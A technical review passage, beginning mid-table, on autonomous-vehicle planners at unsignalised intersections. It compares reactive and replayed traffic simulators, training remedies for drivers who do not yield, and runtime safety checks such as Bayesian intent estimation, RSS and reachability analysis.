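|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | Recording | 68.8 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 42.8 | 46.1 | 43 | 41 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Imitation and rules | 76.1 | 67.4 | 76 | 72 |
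| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 | 62 | 55 |

The two groups' IDM scores agree to within about a point, so their tests were nearly the same. Their results diverge only when learned models control the other cars. The human path then gains 17 points under one learned model and loses 5 under the other. The traffic model must therefore account for most of the disagreement on this set of scenarios.

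SMART controls every surrounding vehicle, while nuPlan-R controls only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle and has the rest follow their recordings. nuPlan-R's selection favours cars that are close, have a high relative speed or travel at an angle to the ego vehicle, so a car on a crossing path is likely to be among those that react. It generates the selected cars' movements with a diffusion model, which starts from random movements and gradually removes the noise, and updates them ten times a second, compared with twice a second for SMART.

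Keeping most cars on their recorded paths preserves much of the original scene, which probably explains why the human path still works so well in nuPlan-R. Imitation planners may also benefit, because the scene still looks like their training data. The diffusion model also takes goals for the cars as input. If those goals come from the recordings, even the reactive cars would tend to end up where the real ones did.

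In the table, the three imitation planners and the human path all do best in diffusion traffic, next best in IDM traffic and worst in SMART traffic. PDM-Closed does best in IDM traffic instead. Imitation planners seem to score well wherever the traffic leaves room for the recorded human path, whether or not the cars react. This pattern comes from only three traffic models, but it also fits the Val14 results, where the scores of PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and the human path all drop from replay to IDM and again from IDM to SMART.

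Both groups argue that their traffic is more realistic than IDM, so claims of realism don't settle which scores to believe. Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART cars are on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. If that held throughout a test, the recorded human path should be much safer among SMART cars than among IDM cars, but it scores lower. The error is probably larger in full 15-second runs, where the model continues from its own earlier predictions. nuPlan-R's traffic closely matches recorded traffic partly because some of its cars are recordings.

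An experiment could test the explanation by letting SMART control only the cars that nuPlan-R selects while the rest follow their recordings. If the scores of the human path and the imitation planners then recovered, selective replay would be the main cause. Otherwise, the more likely cause would be the way the two models drive.

### The IDM car that forces its way through

In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a junction from the right. When IDM controls it, the car drives on as though it had priority, because it doesn't recognise the ego vehicle as something to respond to. Their learned car gives way in the same scene. Elsewhere in the junction, an IDM car keeps to the centre of its lane and cuts into the ego vehicle's path, whereas the learned car adjusts its turn to leave room.

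This is a single illustrated scene, so it doesn't show how often IDM cars behave this way, but the behavior is what one would expect from the IDM formula. It also helps explain why Fu and colleagues describe IDM cars as so accommodating that a policy can exploit them, while Peng and colleagues describe them as uncooperative at junctions. An IDM car brakes for an ego vehicle already in front of it but may ignore one still approaching from the side.

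A policy trained among IDM cars could therefore learn that it is safe to pull out in front of traffic because the traffic then stops, without learning to negotiate who goes first. When an imitation planner moves from replay to IDM traffic, the crossing car may not react to it in either test until their paths overlap. In replay, the car repeats its movements from a real encounter in which one driver let the other go. In IDM traffic, there is no such agreement, so the planner may have to give way to a car that the recorded driver could safely have gone ahead of.

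## Training policies to cope with drivers who do not yield

Stable-BC and CCIL, the methods in the intersection experiment, never train the policy on situations where the other driver does not yield. Other remedies add new training situations, a new way of judging the policy's actions, or both.

### Perturbing the ego vehicle's path

One early remedy is to train the policy to recover from its own errors. DART (Laskey et al., 2017), which appeared in the quadrotor test, does this by disturbing the demonstrator while the data is being recorded. ChauffeurNet, a planner by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), instead perturbs the ego vehicle's path in ordinary recordings.

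Suppose a recording shows the ego vehicle approaching a junction while another driver brakes for it. A perturbed copy might start the ego vehicle 1 m further back and label a path that rejoins the original one as correct. Training on many such copies should make the ego vehicle's feedback on its own error more negative. But the other driver brakes in every copy, so the training data still has no examples of a driver who doesn't. In the earlier example, a policy with a feedback of −1 was in the conflict zone at the same time as a driver who held his speed. Perturbation would make the policy return even more reliably to a path that was safe only because the other driver braked.

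Even for the ego vehicle's own errors, perturbing training examples has limits. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested Diffusion Planner, which already trains with perturbed versions of half its examples, by adding noise to its steering and acceleration. Under strong noise, its nuPlan score among IDM cars fell from 83 to almost 40. The paper's own planner, also called DriveMLP, stayed above 82. It drives during training and so learns from its own mistakes. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues argue that perturbations chosen in advance can't adapt to a policy's particular weaknesses.

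The path a planner is trained to follow in each perturbed situation also matters. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the ego vehicle by up to 20 m along the road and 2 m to the side, rendered what its cameras would see from there, and added these scenes to real training data. They compared human paths that lead back to the recording with new paths planned from the shifted position by the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. Training on the human paths worked better only when there were few simulated scenes. As more were added, planners trained on the human paths stopped improving earlier and at lower scores than those trained on PDM-Closed's paths. These scores cover all kinds of driving, but the result makes sense for junctions too, where a new plan can respond to the other car's actual position.

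### Searching for drivers who cause trouble

*Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* (Du, Acerbo and colleagues, 2022) varies the other drivers instead. The driver's risk field is a model of how dangerous the road ahead seems to a person. A simulated driver chooses speed and steering to keep the perceived risk below a threshold, and different parameter values make the driver cautious or aggressive. In the paper's simulator, these drivers keep to their recorded paths and only their speeds vary. For each scene, a program tries every combination of cautious and aggressive drivers (16 for four cars) and keeps the one that best crowds the cars together and causes accidents.

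In 1,250 four-second scenes, Du and colleagues' policy had one collision in replay and eight in these critical versions. In seven of the eight, the ego vehicle was struck at the rear, so the policy's main fault seemed to be passivity. The policy had originally trained for 30 hours. The researchers retrained it for two more on demonstrations in which the risk model had changed the ego vehicle's speed so that it sped up when a car closed in from behind. The retrained policy had five collisions in the critical scenes and still one in replay, but instances of high-risk driving in the critical scenes rose from 60 to 111.

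A fall from eight collisions to five could easily be chance. The study is also weak evidence about training with hostile drivers, because Du and colleagues used the critical scenes only for testing. The new training data changed only how the ego vehicle drove. In an illustrated scene, the retrained vehicle speeds up and gets through a junction where the original was hit from behind. Speeding up is a good response to a car behind, but it works against a crossing driver only if there is still time to go first. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle would have to average 12 m/s instead of 10 to go first.

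### Mixing replayed and reactive cars

Replayed traffic differs from traffic that never yields because replayed drivers repeat every stop they made for the human driver in the recording. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that a policy can exploit these stops by waiting for a gap that the recording guarantees.

One approach replays only some of the surrounding cars and has a network move the others. For each car it moves, the network uses the ego vehicle's position and a point that the car reached in the recording, so the car can respond to the ego vehicle but still heads roughly where the real one went. During training, the policy drives the ego vehicle for two seconds at a time. The loss then compares the policy's next predictions with the human driver's path, so the policy has to learn to steer back from wherever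 the vehicle ended up.

Yadav and Meisen trained three versions of the policy: one with all the other cars replayed, one with all of them reactive, and one with half of each. They tested each version in six-second runs on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city drives, with every surrounding car replayed. The figures are collision rates in percent.

| Cars during training | New plan every 2 s | New plan every 1 s | New plan every 0.5 s |
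|---|---|---|---|
| All replayed | 2.38 ± 0.10 | 2.24 ± 0.16 | 3.08 ± 0.22 |
| All reactive | 2.24 ± 0.10 | 2.10 ± 0.15 | 3.35 ± 0.44 |
| Half and half | 2.18 ± 0.14 | 2.00 ± 0.16 | 3.10 ± 0.25 |

Training with half the cars reactive did best at the first two settings, although its advantage over all-reactive training was smaller than the spread between runs. Mixtures with a quarter or three quarters of the cars reactive generally did worse than the even mixture.

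Reactive training led to over 23% fewer collisions than replay training in the first second, but replay training did better between 4 and 6 seconds, especially when the policy replanned every half-second. Yadav and Meisen think that policies learn to negotiate from reactive cars, but that these cars may drift or become passive over longer runs, whereas replayed cars remain assertive.

The first half of this explanation is hard to test in replay because the replayed cars cannot negotiate. The early gain shows only that the policy was better at avoiding unresponsive cars. The evidence for that gain is also weaker than it looks. Yadav and Meisen report it for every replanning interval, but at intervals of 1 second or more, the ego vehicle follows its first plan throughout the first second, so the figures for those intervals repeat a single measurement.

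A mixture can also cause a new error if the policy can't tell in time which kind of driver it faces. In the earlier example with both cars at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle should hold its speed if the other driver gives way and slow to an average of about 5.7 m/s if he doesn't. A policy that minimises squared error over equal numbers of both cases will output about 7.9 m/s. At that speed, the ego vehicle occupies the conflict zone from about 2.5 to 3.8 seconds, while a driver who doesn't slow down occupies it from 2.5 to 3.5. The cars overlap for nearly a second, about twice as long as if the ego vehicle hadn't slowed.

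A policy that can represent several distinct plans should avoid this averaging. Consistent with this, Tian and colleagues found that LTF, a planner that outputs a single path, stopped improving and began to get worse once simulated scenes were as numerous as real ones, while the diffusion-based DiffusionDrive kept improving. They attribute the difference to the growing number of valid answers for similar scenes. A policy with two good plans still has to choose between them.

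Tian and colleagues also compared simulated training data with and without reactive traffic, using IDM for the reactive cars. They evaluated the planner GTRS-Dense, which scores a large set of candidate paths and picks the best, on navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenes.

| Simulated training data | Scenes | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Non-reactive traffic | 141,000 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
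| Reactive traffic | 120,000 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| Reactive traffic | 167,000 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

Most of the improvement came from having simulated scenes at all. Reactive traffic added another 0.7 or 1.1 points, even with fewer scenes. But navhard also uses reactive traffic, so part of that gain may come from training on the same kind of traffic as the test. A benchmark with non-reactive cars might favour the non-reactive dataset.

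### Adding a reward for avoiding collisions

A reward can guide a policy in situations missing from the demonstrations. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo, introduced BC-SAC, a method that adds to the imitation loss a reward that falls when the ego vehicle comes too close to another road user or the edge of the road. The policy learns mainly from imitation in familiar situations and from the reward in unfamiliar ones.

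The researchers used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and replayed all other road users. A separate network estimated how likely each ten-second segment was to produce a collision or near miss. The researchers trained all the methods in the table below on the hardest 10% of segments. MGAIL is related to GAIL and, like GAIL, lets the policy drive during training. SAC is a reinforcement-learning method that learns only from the reward. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

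| Method | Failures, hardest 1% (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Distance relative to the human driver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.45 | 97 |
| SAC | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.81 | 88 |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 55% fewer than behaviour cloning. Over all scenes, it did slightly worse than MGAIL and covered only 88% of the distance the human driver did.

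This training addresses drivers who don't yield. If the human waited for a crossing car and the policy goes instead, the replayed car keeps coming and the policy loses reward. But the policy also has to cope with replayed cars that can't adjust when it drives more slowly than the human did. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, another car ran into the ego vehicle because the ego vehicle had departed from the recording. Adding a small reward for progress made BC-SAC cover more distance without much loss of safety. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how people would respond to unusual behaviour by the ego vehicle, and suggest adding reactive drivers.

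Later work has mostly supported combining imitation with reinforcement learning. *IGDrivSim* (2024) studies policies that can see less than the human demonstrator could. Adding reinforcement learning with a weight of 0.05, against 1 for imitation, improved the safety metrics. Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network on nuPlan with behaviour cloning alone and with the combination. The behaviour cloning score fell from 54 in replay to 32 among IDM cars, while the combination's score was nearly unchanged, at 77 and 78.

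However, a reward depends only on what happens in the simulator. The DQN policies in Waymax showed that a policy rewarded for avoiding collisions among cars that brake may learn to rely on those cars to do the braking.

### Self-play with random rewards

BehaviorBench showed that self-play alone doesn't prepare a policy for unfamiliar drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents GigaFlow, a simulator in which the copies of the policy drive differently from one another. Training varies the reward weights, so the same network learns many driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this a compelling answer to the weakness they found in plain self-play.

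The weights a driver gives to delay and collisions can change whether he yields. Suppose that pulling out now would save 3 points of delay but carry a 10% risk of a collision. A driver who loses 10 points in a collision has an expected loss of 1, so he goes. A driver who loses 50 has an expected loss of 5, so he waits. A policy that encounters both drivers without access to their weights has to predict from their movements which one will yield.

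The GigaFlow policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it beat earlier planners on recorded scenes with human drivers, without training on human data, and that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes the long-run robustness test, with over 3 million km between incidents, as a self-play evaluation, so the surrounding cars came from the same training. The 17.5-year average is therefore weaker evidence of how the policy copes with drivers who ignore it.

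That paper also describes an attempt to reproduce GigaFlow with different software and several changes to the training. The new policies performed worse than GigaFlow, but the varied rewards did produce the intended range of driving styles. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises how similar the simulated cars remain, noting that they all have the same dynamics and drive on synthetic maps. *SHRED* (2026) adds that even pedestrians and cyclists follow the same vehicle model.

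Self-play drivers may also develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving predicts. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) keeps self-play but replaces reinforcement learning with DAgger, so that a policy can learn efficiently from camera images.

The main gap in training is probably the extreme case of a driver who never yields. If simulated drivers are penalized for collisions, they have a reason to brake at the last moment, and the policy can learn to rely on this braking. A developer could close this gap by adding some cars that hold their speed whatever happens.

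### Training in replay on purpose

Canevaro and colleagues train DriveMLP entirely among replayed cars because their reward requires it. At each step, the reward measures how closely the ego vehicle follows the human driver:

$$r = 0.7\,e^{-\delta/(3\kappa)} + 0.3\,e^{-|\Delta v|/4}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the human's position at that moment, $\kappa$ is the distance the human covered in the last step, and $\Delta v$ is their difference in speed in m/s. The full formula adds a small constant to $\kappa$ so that it works when the human is standing still. If the human moved 1 m in the last step and the ego vehicle is 1 m behind and 1 m/s slower, the reward is 0.74 out of 1. The episode ends with a penalty if the ego vehicle hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from the recording.

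If the other cars reacted to the ego vehicle, the human's path would no longer be a reliable guide. Suppose the human waited for a crossing car, but a reactive version of that car stops to let the ego vehicle through. The ego vehicle should then go, but the reward would still be higher for waiting. In replay, the crossing car moves as it did in reality, so copying the human remains right as long as the ego vehicle stays close to the recording.

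With this reward, DriveMLP scored 90.4 in replay and 86.5 among IDM cars, a drop about half as large as those of Diffusion Planner and PlanTF. Contact with unresponsive cars was important to the training. When the researchers let episodes continue after a collision, the replay score fell to 80.1.

Training in replay helps even among cars that react. Canevaro and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary imitation planners learn to rely on patterns in the recorded movements of other cars, while DriveMLP relies more on its own motion. Their evidence is indirect. Adding information about the ego vehicle's motion, such as its speed and acceleration, raised DriveMLP's replay score from 79 to 90 but slightly lowered the score of the same network trained by behaviour cloning.

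The advantage is less consistent at intersections. Canevaro and colleagues reran Diffusion Planner on Val14 for this comparison. In each pair of figures, the first is for replay and the second is for IDM traffic.

| Scenario | DriveMLP | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a left turn | 88.6 → 74.1 | 86.7 → 72.5 |
| Starting a right turn | 83.4 → 76.4 | 84.1 → 68.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | 94.0 → 87.7 | 93.7 → 82.2 |
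| All scenarios | 90.4 → 86.5 | 89.9 → 83.0 |

DriveMLP lost more points in each intersection scenario than overall, and on left turns it lost as many as Diffusion Planner. Canevaro and colleagues note that the training data contain no scenarios of this type. On the harder Test14-hard set, Diffusion Planner was better at crossing intersections, scoring 89 both in replay and among IDM cars, compared with DriveMLP's 84 and 81. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that replay training solves the problem of who goes first.

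### Waiting for a gap that doesn't come

Training only with drivers who never yield would teach a policy to enter a junction only when it can clear it without anyone slowing down. For example, a 5 m long ego vehicle starting from rest at the edge of the 5 m conflict zone must travel 10 m to clear it, which takes about 3.2 seconds at an acceleration of 2 m/s². If cars on the other road travel at 10 m/s, arrive every 3.5 seconds and each occupy the zone for one second, the zone is clear for only 2.5 seconds at a time. The policy will then wait for as long as this traffic lasts, even though a driver braking at only 1.4 m/s² would let it through.

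In one similar failure among IDM cars, DriveMLP does not enter the intersection during the brief time it is clear. But DriveMLP trained in replay, where some drivers give way at the times they did in the recording, so this is an imperfect example of what happens after training with drivers who never yield.

How cautious a policy should be depends on how common drivers who do not yield are. If the policy loses 5 points for missing a gap and 1,000 for a collision, it should go only when the chance of a collision is below 0.5%. A policy trained on these penalties in a simulator where half the drivers never yield will therefore wait unless it can see that the other car is slowing. The proportion of such drivers in training acts as an assumption about real traffic, and a developer who exaggerates it to be safe will get a policy that blocks junctions.

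When human drivers don't know whether another car will yield, they often edge forward and watch whether it slows. A policy could learn to do this only from traffic that includes both drivers who yield and drivers who don't, because edging forward achieves nothing if nobody yields and is unnecessary if everybody does. This seems the best argument for training in mixed traffic, but Yadav and Meisen's tests couldn't measure the skill because the other cars were replayed from recordings and couldn't react.

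### Which remedies have faced non-reactive drivers at intersections

Yadav and Meisen measured the largest gains at real intersections on DeepScenario, a dataset of traffic recorded by drones. They compared closed-loop training, in which the policy drives, with training on fixed recordings. In tests where the other cars were replayed and the policy replanned every second, closed-loop training reduced the collision rate at one Frankfurt junction from 10.1% to 2.1%, and by between 42% and 71% at three other locations. Yadav and Meisen compared reactive with replayed training traffic only on nuScenes, not in these tests.

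| Remedy | Test with non-reactive cars at intersections | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed ego path | Diffusion Planner in nuPlan replay | The same planner without perturbation |
| Driver's risk field | Replay, but no separate intersection results | Training with the critical drivers themselves |
| Half replayed, half reactive cars | DeepScenario | The effect of the mixture at intersections |
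| SimScale's reactive data | None, since navhard has reactive traffic | Any non-reactive crossing |
| Imitation with a safety reward (BC-SAC) | Hard scenes in replay, with one intersection illustrated | A separate intersection score |
| Self-play with random rewards (GigaFlow) | Headline results cover whole benchmarks | A driver who ignores the ego vehicle |
| Replay training (DriveMLP) | nuPlan turns and crossings | The same reward among other kinds of driver |

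None of these tests takes a policy trained among drivers who make room and runs it with a driver who doesn't, leaving everything else unchanged. Mehta and colleagues did this for Stable-BC and CCIL, but they measured cost, not collisions. Making the same change at a simulated crossing, and recording collisions and waiting times separately, would show whether any of these remedies reduces collisions or only makes the policy wait longer.

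## Checks and fallbacks while the vehicle is driving

A vehicle whose policy was never trained with non-yielding drivers can still avoid one if it recognises in time that the driver is not yielding. It can monitor how the driver responds, test each planned move against what the driver might do, or switch to a different planner. Each method has to work while the vehicle still has room to stop.

### The last point at which the vehicle can stop

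A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ that takes $t_r$ seconds to respond and then brakes at a rate $b$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m. If the vehicle detects only 12 m before the conflict zone that the other car will not yield, it has 7 m left when the brakes take effect and must brake at about 7.1 m/s² to stop in time. That is near the tyres' limit on a dry road and probably beyond it on a wet one. With braking of 5 m/s², the vehicle would stop 3 m inside the zone.

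The ego vehicle loses its other options for avoiding a collision at about the same time as it loses the option of stopping. In the earlier example with both cars at 10 m/s, the other car is 17 m from the zone when the ego vehicle is at 12 m. To clear the zone first, the ego vehicle would have to accelerate at about 6.9 m/s² after its response time, which few cars can do. Passing behind the other car requires braking at the same 7.1 m/s² as stopping, because the other car doesn't leave the zone for another 2.7 seconds.

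Detection must therefore come before commitment, and in this example there is almost no time for it. The ego vehicle starts 20 m from the zone and reaches the 17.5 m point after a quarter of a second. By then, a driver braking at 2 m/s² has slowed by only 0.5 m/s. Slowing down early gives the ego vehicle much more time. At 8 m/s its stopping distance is 12 m, so if it reaches the 17.5 m point at that speed, it can watch the other driver for another 0.7 seconds before committing.

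### Estimating whether the other driver will yield

The simplest estimate compares two hypotheses, that the driver yields and that he ignores the ego vehicle. After each measurement $z$, Bayes' rule updates the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{ignores} \mid z)}{P(\text{yields} \mid z)} = \frac{P(\text{ignores})}{P(\text{yields})} \times \frac{p(z \mid \text{ignores})}{p(z \mid \text{yields})}$$

*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a model of this kind for lane changes. The model distinguishes "yielding" from "passing" drivers and uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for each measured quantity under each intention.

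At a hypothetical crossing, one driver in ten ignores the ego vehicle and holds his speed, while the rest yield by braking at 2 m/s². The ego vehicle measures the other driver's acceleration every 0.25 s with a standard error of 1 m/s². A reading of zero is then $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely from a driver who ignores the ego vehicle as from one who yields. One such reading raises the probability that the driver is ignoring it from 10% to 45%, and a second raises it to 86%. Two readings of −2 m/s² would instead lower the probability from 10% to 0.2%.

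With the penalties used earlier, the ego vehicle should go only if the risk of a collision is below 0.5%. Establishing that takes two readings of clear braking, or 5 m of travel, so the ego vehicle has to start measuring at least 22.5 m from the zone. Real measurement errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so the estimate would take longer.

A bigger problem is that drivers who intend to yield may not have started braking yet. If half of them brake later, two readings of zero acceleration raise the probability that the other driver is ignoring the ego vehicle to only 18%, and more such readings hardly change this until the late brakers would have started. But the ego vehicle can plan to stop without establishing that he is ignoring it, and proceed only if his braking shows that he is yielding. In this example, two readings of −2 m/s² are still enough to show that.

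The cue can include acceleration as well as braking or holding speed. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) describes how human drivers respond to automated vehicles at a simple crossing. In one scenario, the modelled driver brakes harder as the automated vehicle nears the intersection, then eases off and accelerates as his path clears. The strongest signal therefore comes late, when the automated vehicle may already be committed to crossing. If the automated vehicle never yields, the driver's response sometimes includes accelerating, apparently because he expects the vehicle to be gone soon. The two-hypothesis test would wrongly count this acceleration as evidence that he isn't responding to the vehicle.

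### Forecasts that widen when the driver departs from the model

A driver may fit neither hypothesis. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, deal with this by estimating how far to trust the model of the person at all. Their model gives each possible manoeuvre $m$ in situation $y$ a value $Q$, which is higher the better it serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of the manoeuvre is

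$$P(m \mid y; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(y,m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\beta Q(y,m')}}$$

A large $\beta$ means the person almost always chooses the manoeuvre that is best under the model, and a $\beta$ of zero makes every manoeuvre equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its own model, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observed movement. Other researchers had usually interpreted it as the person's rationality.

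Suppose the model of another driver at a crossing assigns values of 0 to braking, −1 to holding speed and −2 to accelerating, and the ego vehicle initially gives $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 0$ equal probability. The confident version, $\beta = 3$, gives braking a probability of 95% and holding speed 5%. If the driver holds his speed, the probability of the confident version falls from 50% to 12%, and the forecast probability that he brakes next falls from 64% to 41%. After a second such observation, the confident version is down to 2% and the forecast is spread almost evenly over all three manoeuvres. A planner that avoids every likely position of the other car then has to leave much more room.

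This forecast is vaguer than it needs to be for a driver who holds his speed, because it still assigns braking and accelerating the same probability as continuing at that speed. Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating $\beta$ along with the driver's type, such as distracted, cautious or aggressive. Adding a type that holds its speed would give a sharp forecast for this driver, and a low $\beta$ could still be used for drivers who fit no type.

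The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot, which suits a non-reactive driver well. Its planner accepts only plans with a collision probability below a threshold, set at 1% in the demonstrations. To save time, it checks only the riskiest single moment of a plan, which can understate the chance of a collision over the whole plan. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic but rely on frequent replanning to correct it, which helps much less when the car is already too close to stop.

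The tests used a simulated quadcopter rather than cars, flying it among replays of 48 paths walked by sixteen people. When people walked around a spill that the robot didn't know about, adjusting the confidence kept the quadcopter farther from them and got it to its goal faster than a fixed high or low confidence. When people headed for a goal unknown to the robot, the distances were similar but the flights were several seconds shorter. When the model was right, all three versions did about equally well.

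The main limit on these forecasts is now how soon the other driver does something informative, rather than computing speed. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, produced such forecasts 125 times a second and tested them on a real robot among several walking people. A car at 10 m/s would move only 8 cm between forecasts. Even after doing something informative, a person can always move in a way to which the model gave too little probability, so a plan that appears safe may not be, as *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) points out.

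### A planner that learns when not to count on cooperation

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to driving. Its planner, BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response), starts with 128 candidate paths for the ego vehicle and five predicted paths for each surrounding car. It then goes through the cars one by one, ten times, and raises the weight of the paths that suit each car best given what the others are likely to do. Each update multiplies a path's weight by $e^{cR}$, where $R$ is the path's reward and $c$ is the planner's confidence that the car is cooperating.

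For example, a path on which the other car keeps coming and hits the ego vehicle might have a reward of −2. At full confidence ($c = 1$), one update cuts the path's weight to 14% of its previous value, so the planner soon predicts that the other driver will avoid the collision. At $c = 0.1$, the update leaves 82% of the weight, so the planner still has to account for a collision.

BIBeR uses Bayes' rule to set $c$, comparing each car's observed position with the original forecast from a prediction network and with a forecast that allows for interaction. The value of $c$ is the probability that the interactive forecast is the better one. This is close to the test between "yields" and "ignores me", except that the original forecast comes from a network trained on recorded drivers, so it may already include the other car slowing down. Because $c$ only compares the two forecasts, both could be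 wrong whatever its value.

In Hagedorn and colleagues' tests with traffic simulated by SMART, a learned model, the confidence estimate improved the time-to-collision score, more so in lane changes through dense traffic than in ordinary driving. The other parts of the overall score showed no consistent trend. BIBeR scored 70 on the lane changes, and a planner that chose from the same kind of candidate paths but assumed everyone else would keep a constant speed scored 63. On the ordinary Val14 scenarios, BIBeR scored about a point lower than that planner. None of these tests measured performance at crossings separately.

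One version of BIBeR first discards candidate paths that would be unsafe if every other car kept its current velocity. On the difficult Test14-hard scenarios, this filter raised the score from 73 to 80 in replay and from 80 to 83 among IDM cars. A crude check that doesn't rely on other drivers reacting can therefore improve a planner that models interaction. On Val14, the gains were smaller, and the gain among IDM cars was slightly larger than in replay, so the benefit doesn't depend only on whether the traffic reacts.

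### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safety filter doesn't try to work out the other driver's intentions. It permits a manoeuvre only if certain conditions hold, whatever the learned policy prefers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of such conditions, and Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, combine it with behaviour cloning. When the ego vehicle has to give way to a crossing car, at least one of these must be true:

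- The ego vehicle can still stop before the conflict zone.
- It can clear the zone before the other car could arrive, even if that car accelerates as hard as the rules assume. Wang and colleagues add a margin of 0.5 s, because 81% of the 4,057 human crossings they analysed left more than that.
- When it enters the zone, the other car is far enough away to stop with only gentle braking.

In the example with the cars at 20 m and 25 m, suppose the other car has priority and both cars can accelerate at 2 m/s². The ego vehicle would need 2.4 s to clear the zone, but the other car could reach it in 2.1 s. When the ego vehicle entered the zone, the other driver would have to brake at 6.3 m/s². Neither condition for crossing holds, so the ego vehicle must stop, which it can still do from 20 m.

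The gentle-braking condition can allow a collision when the other driver ignores the ego vehicle. For example, suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at the edge of the zone while another car approaches at 10 m/s from 30 m away. The driver could stop by braking at 1.7 m/s², so the condition allows the ego vehicle to go. The ego vehicle needs 3.2 s to clear the zone, but if the driver holds his speed, he arrives after 3.0 s and hits the back of it. The clearing condition would have ruled out the manoeuvre because it doesn't depend on him braking.

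The guarantee is weaker still when the ego vehicle has priority and the other driver fails to give way, because RSS aims only to keep the ego vehicle from causing a collision. Wang and colleagues treat this failure to yield as an emergency in which the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can. If the ego vehicle is already past its stopping point, it may still be hit through no fault of its own.

People often break this assumption. In recordings from German junctions and roundabouts, Wang and colleagues found that 17.1% of 11,081 crossings violated the RSS conditions, while only 0.01% of 19,671 vehicles exceeded the assumed limits on braking and acceleration. Most of the violations were presumably harmless because the conditions include generous margins, but the proof does not cover any of them.

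Many safety filters let a network issue any command and override the unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes driving less smooth and worsens performance. Their learned policy instead chooses among three ways of approaching a junction, all of which leave the vehicle able to stop. It simulates each 500 times against varied traffic, estimates risk, progress and comfort, and picks the one that best matches how the recorded drivers weighed these.

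The simulator used to test it removes much of the problem. Other cars follow their recordings until one gets too close to the car ahead or begins an unsafe crossing, and then a rule-following simulated driver takes over that car. This prevents the most serious right-of-way violations. Simulated ego vehicles averaged 0.05 collisions each with this change, compared with 2.3 under plain replay. Many of the replay collisions were probably the fault of recorded cars that couldn't adjust, but the difference shows that a proof about blame implies little about collisions when nobody else reacts.

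### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis uses limits on how the other car can move, rather than assumptions about what its driver will do, to compute every position the car could reach at each future moment. The ego vehicle has to avoid all of these positions. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² will be between 6.25 and 24 m further along its path after 2 seconds. If the ego vehicle stays clear of that whole stretch, it doesn't matter whether the driver yields, holds his speed or speeds up. The RSS clearing condition is a simple check of this kind, because it uses the earliest time the other car could arrive.

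This guarantee holds even if another driver breaks the right of way, provided that car stays within the assumed limits and the sensors have detected it. It doesn't cover a car that runs into the stopped ego vehicle. It can also be too strict to use. For example, a car waiting at a side road, 2 m from the conflict zone, could enter the zone in 1.4 s by accelerating at 2 m/s². An ego vehicle on the main road can pass only if, at every moment, it could either stop before the zone or clear it within 1.4 s. No steady speed satisfies this, even with braking of 8 m/s², so a strict filter would never let the ego vehicle drive past the waiting car.

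Right-of-way rules solve this by assuming that the waiting driver stays put, but a non-yielding driver violates that assumption. A possible compromise is to apply the strict check only after the other car starts to move or its driver's estimated responsiveness falls. The guarantee then depends on that estimate being correct and early enough.

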